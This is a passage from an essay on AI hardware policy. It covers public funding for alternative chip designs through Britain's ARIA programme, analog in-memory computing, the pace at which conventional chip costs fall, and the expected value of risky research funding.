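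If their rule is right, governments and companies should find it fairly easy to favour one architecture over another that performs about equally well, because the two are good substitutes. But they would gain little performance by doing so. Steering AI's technical path this way would be worthwhile mainly if the architectures differed in some other way, such as how much electricity they use or how many companies can afford to make them.

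### Public money for other kinds of hardware

Hooker thinks private companies will neglect hardware with no immediate commercial use, and she wants sustained public funding to fill the gap. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying this with a programme that aims to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold and started with £42 million, according to PublicTechnology's *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to 'redefine' computing and cut costs* (2024). The programme now has nearly £100 million, ARIA's *Scaling Compute* reports. Its research covers faster connections between chips, new ways to carry out basic calculations, and software that estimates the cost and performance of combinations of algorithm and hardware that nobody has built yet.

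Bramhavar (2023), in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, sets out the reasoning. Brains process information far more efficiently than computers do. They don't separate memory from computation, they tolerate noise, and they don't work in fixed time steps. One way to imitate them is to let physics do the arithmetic. When a voltage $V_k$ drives a current through a resistor with conductance $G_{ik}$, the current is the product of the two, and currents that meet in one wire add up:

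$$I_i = \sum_k G_{ik} V_k$$

The circuit multiplies a row of a matrix by a list of numbers without moving the matrix out of memory. Researchers have projected efficiency gains of more than a thousandfold for designs of this kind, although with limited precision. AI tolerates low precision better than most software, but a real system must also get data in and out of the circuit, which can cancel much of the gain.

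If such a circuit works, it will do what today's neural networks need. That would greatly benefit AI users and reduce the dominance of today's chip companies, but it would also increase dense networks' advantage over methods that GPUs run badly. Other parts of Bramhavar's plan come closer to Hooker's concern. He wanted hardware for random sampling and for training methods that don't use backpropagation, though he admitted that those methods had not yet been shown to work at scale or on transformers.

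The programme has since moved towards existing models. Bramhavar consulted experts and found that most AI hardware research was about running models, and that hardware for training them was an underserved opportunity. Yet ARIA's largest single commitment is £50 million for a Scaling Inference Lab, to which a government department is adding £20 million. Inference means running a trained model. ARIA says newcomers lack an open platform for demonstrating their technology because large closed systems dominate the market. Each of the lab's racks will contain one unproven component in an otherwise working system, so that users can run real models on it and compare it with commercial products. ARIA says one partner, Lumai, can use light to cut data centres' power consumption by 90% and run 50 times as fast. The lab should find out how much of that improvement a complete system achieves.

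ARIA's whole programme costs much less than the $500 million that industry sources estimated for a single version of an ambitious chip. Hooker thought in 2020 that even a $1.5 billion American programme and a $47 billion Chinese fund might be woefully inadequate, because hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Public programmes also have to continue after their directors leave. Bramhavar's term as director is nearing its end, as planned under ARIA's rules, and the agency has been recruiting successors.

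Ordinary chips will keep improving in the meantime. At 49% a year, their performance per dollar rises about 54-fold in ten years, so hardware a thousand times cheaper than today's would be only about 19 times cheaper than its competitors if it arrived a decade from now. After a little over 17 years it would have no advantage. The specialised machines of the 1980s failed in a similar way. Bramhavar argued that the long fall in the cost of computing had clearly ended, which would make his target easier to defend, but Epoch AI's figures since 2023 don't support that claim.

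A research programme that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth funding. Suppose the world spends £100 billion a year on AI hardware, and a £100 million programme has a 1% chance of cutting that spending by a tenth. The expected saving in a single year is £100 million, enough to cover the programme's cost. Most of the saving would go to people outside Britain, which is a reason for countries to share the cost.

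That calculation estimates the value of cheaper computing for the methods we already have. A government that wants to find out whether better methods lost because of their hardware should probably begin by funding good kernels for a few neglected methods and training runs on existing machines, which would be less expensive than new chips. The runs would show which methods scale well per operation, and only those would need hardware of their own. ARIA's lab could then build a rack for the most promising one, which would test Hooker's argument more directly than any of the four systems the lab has announced so far.
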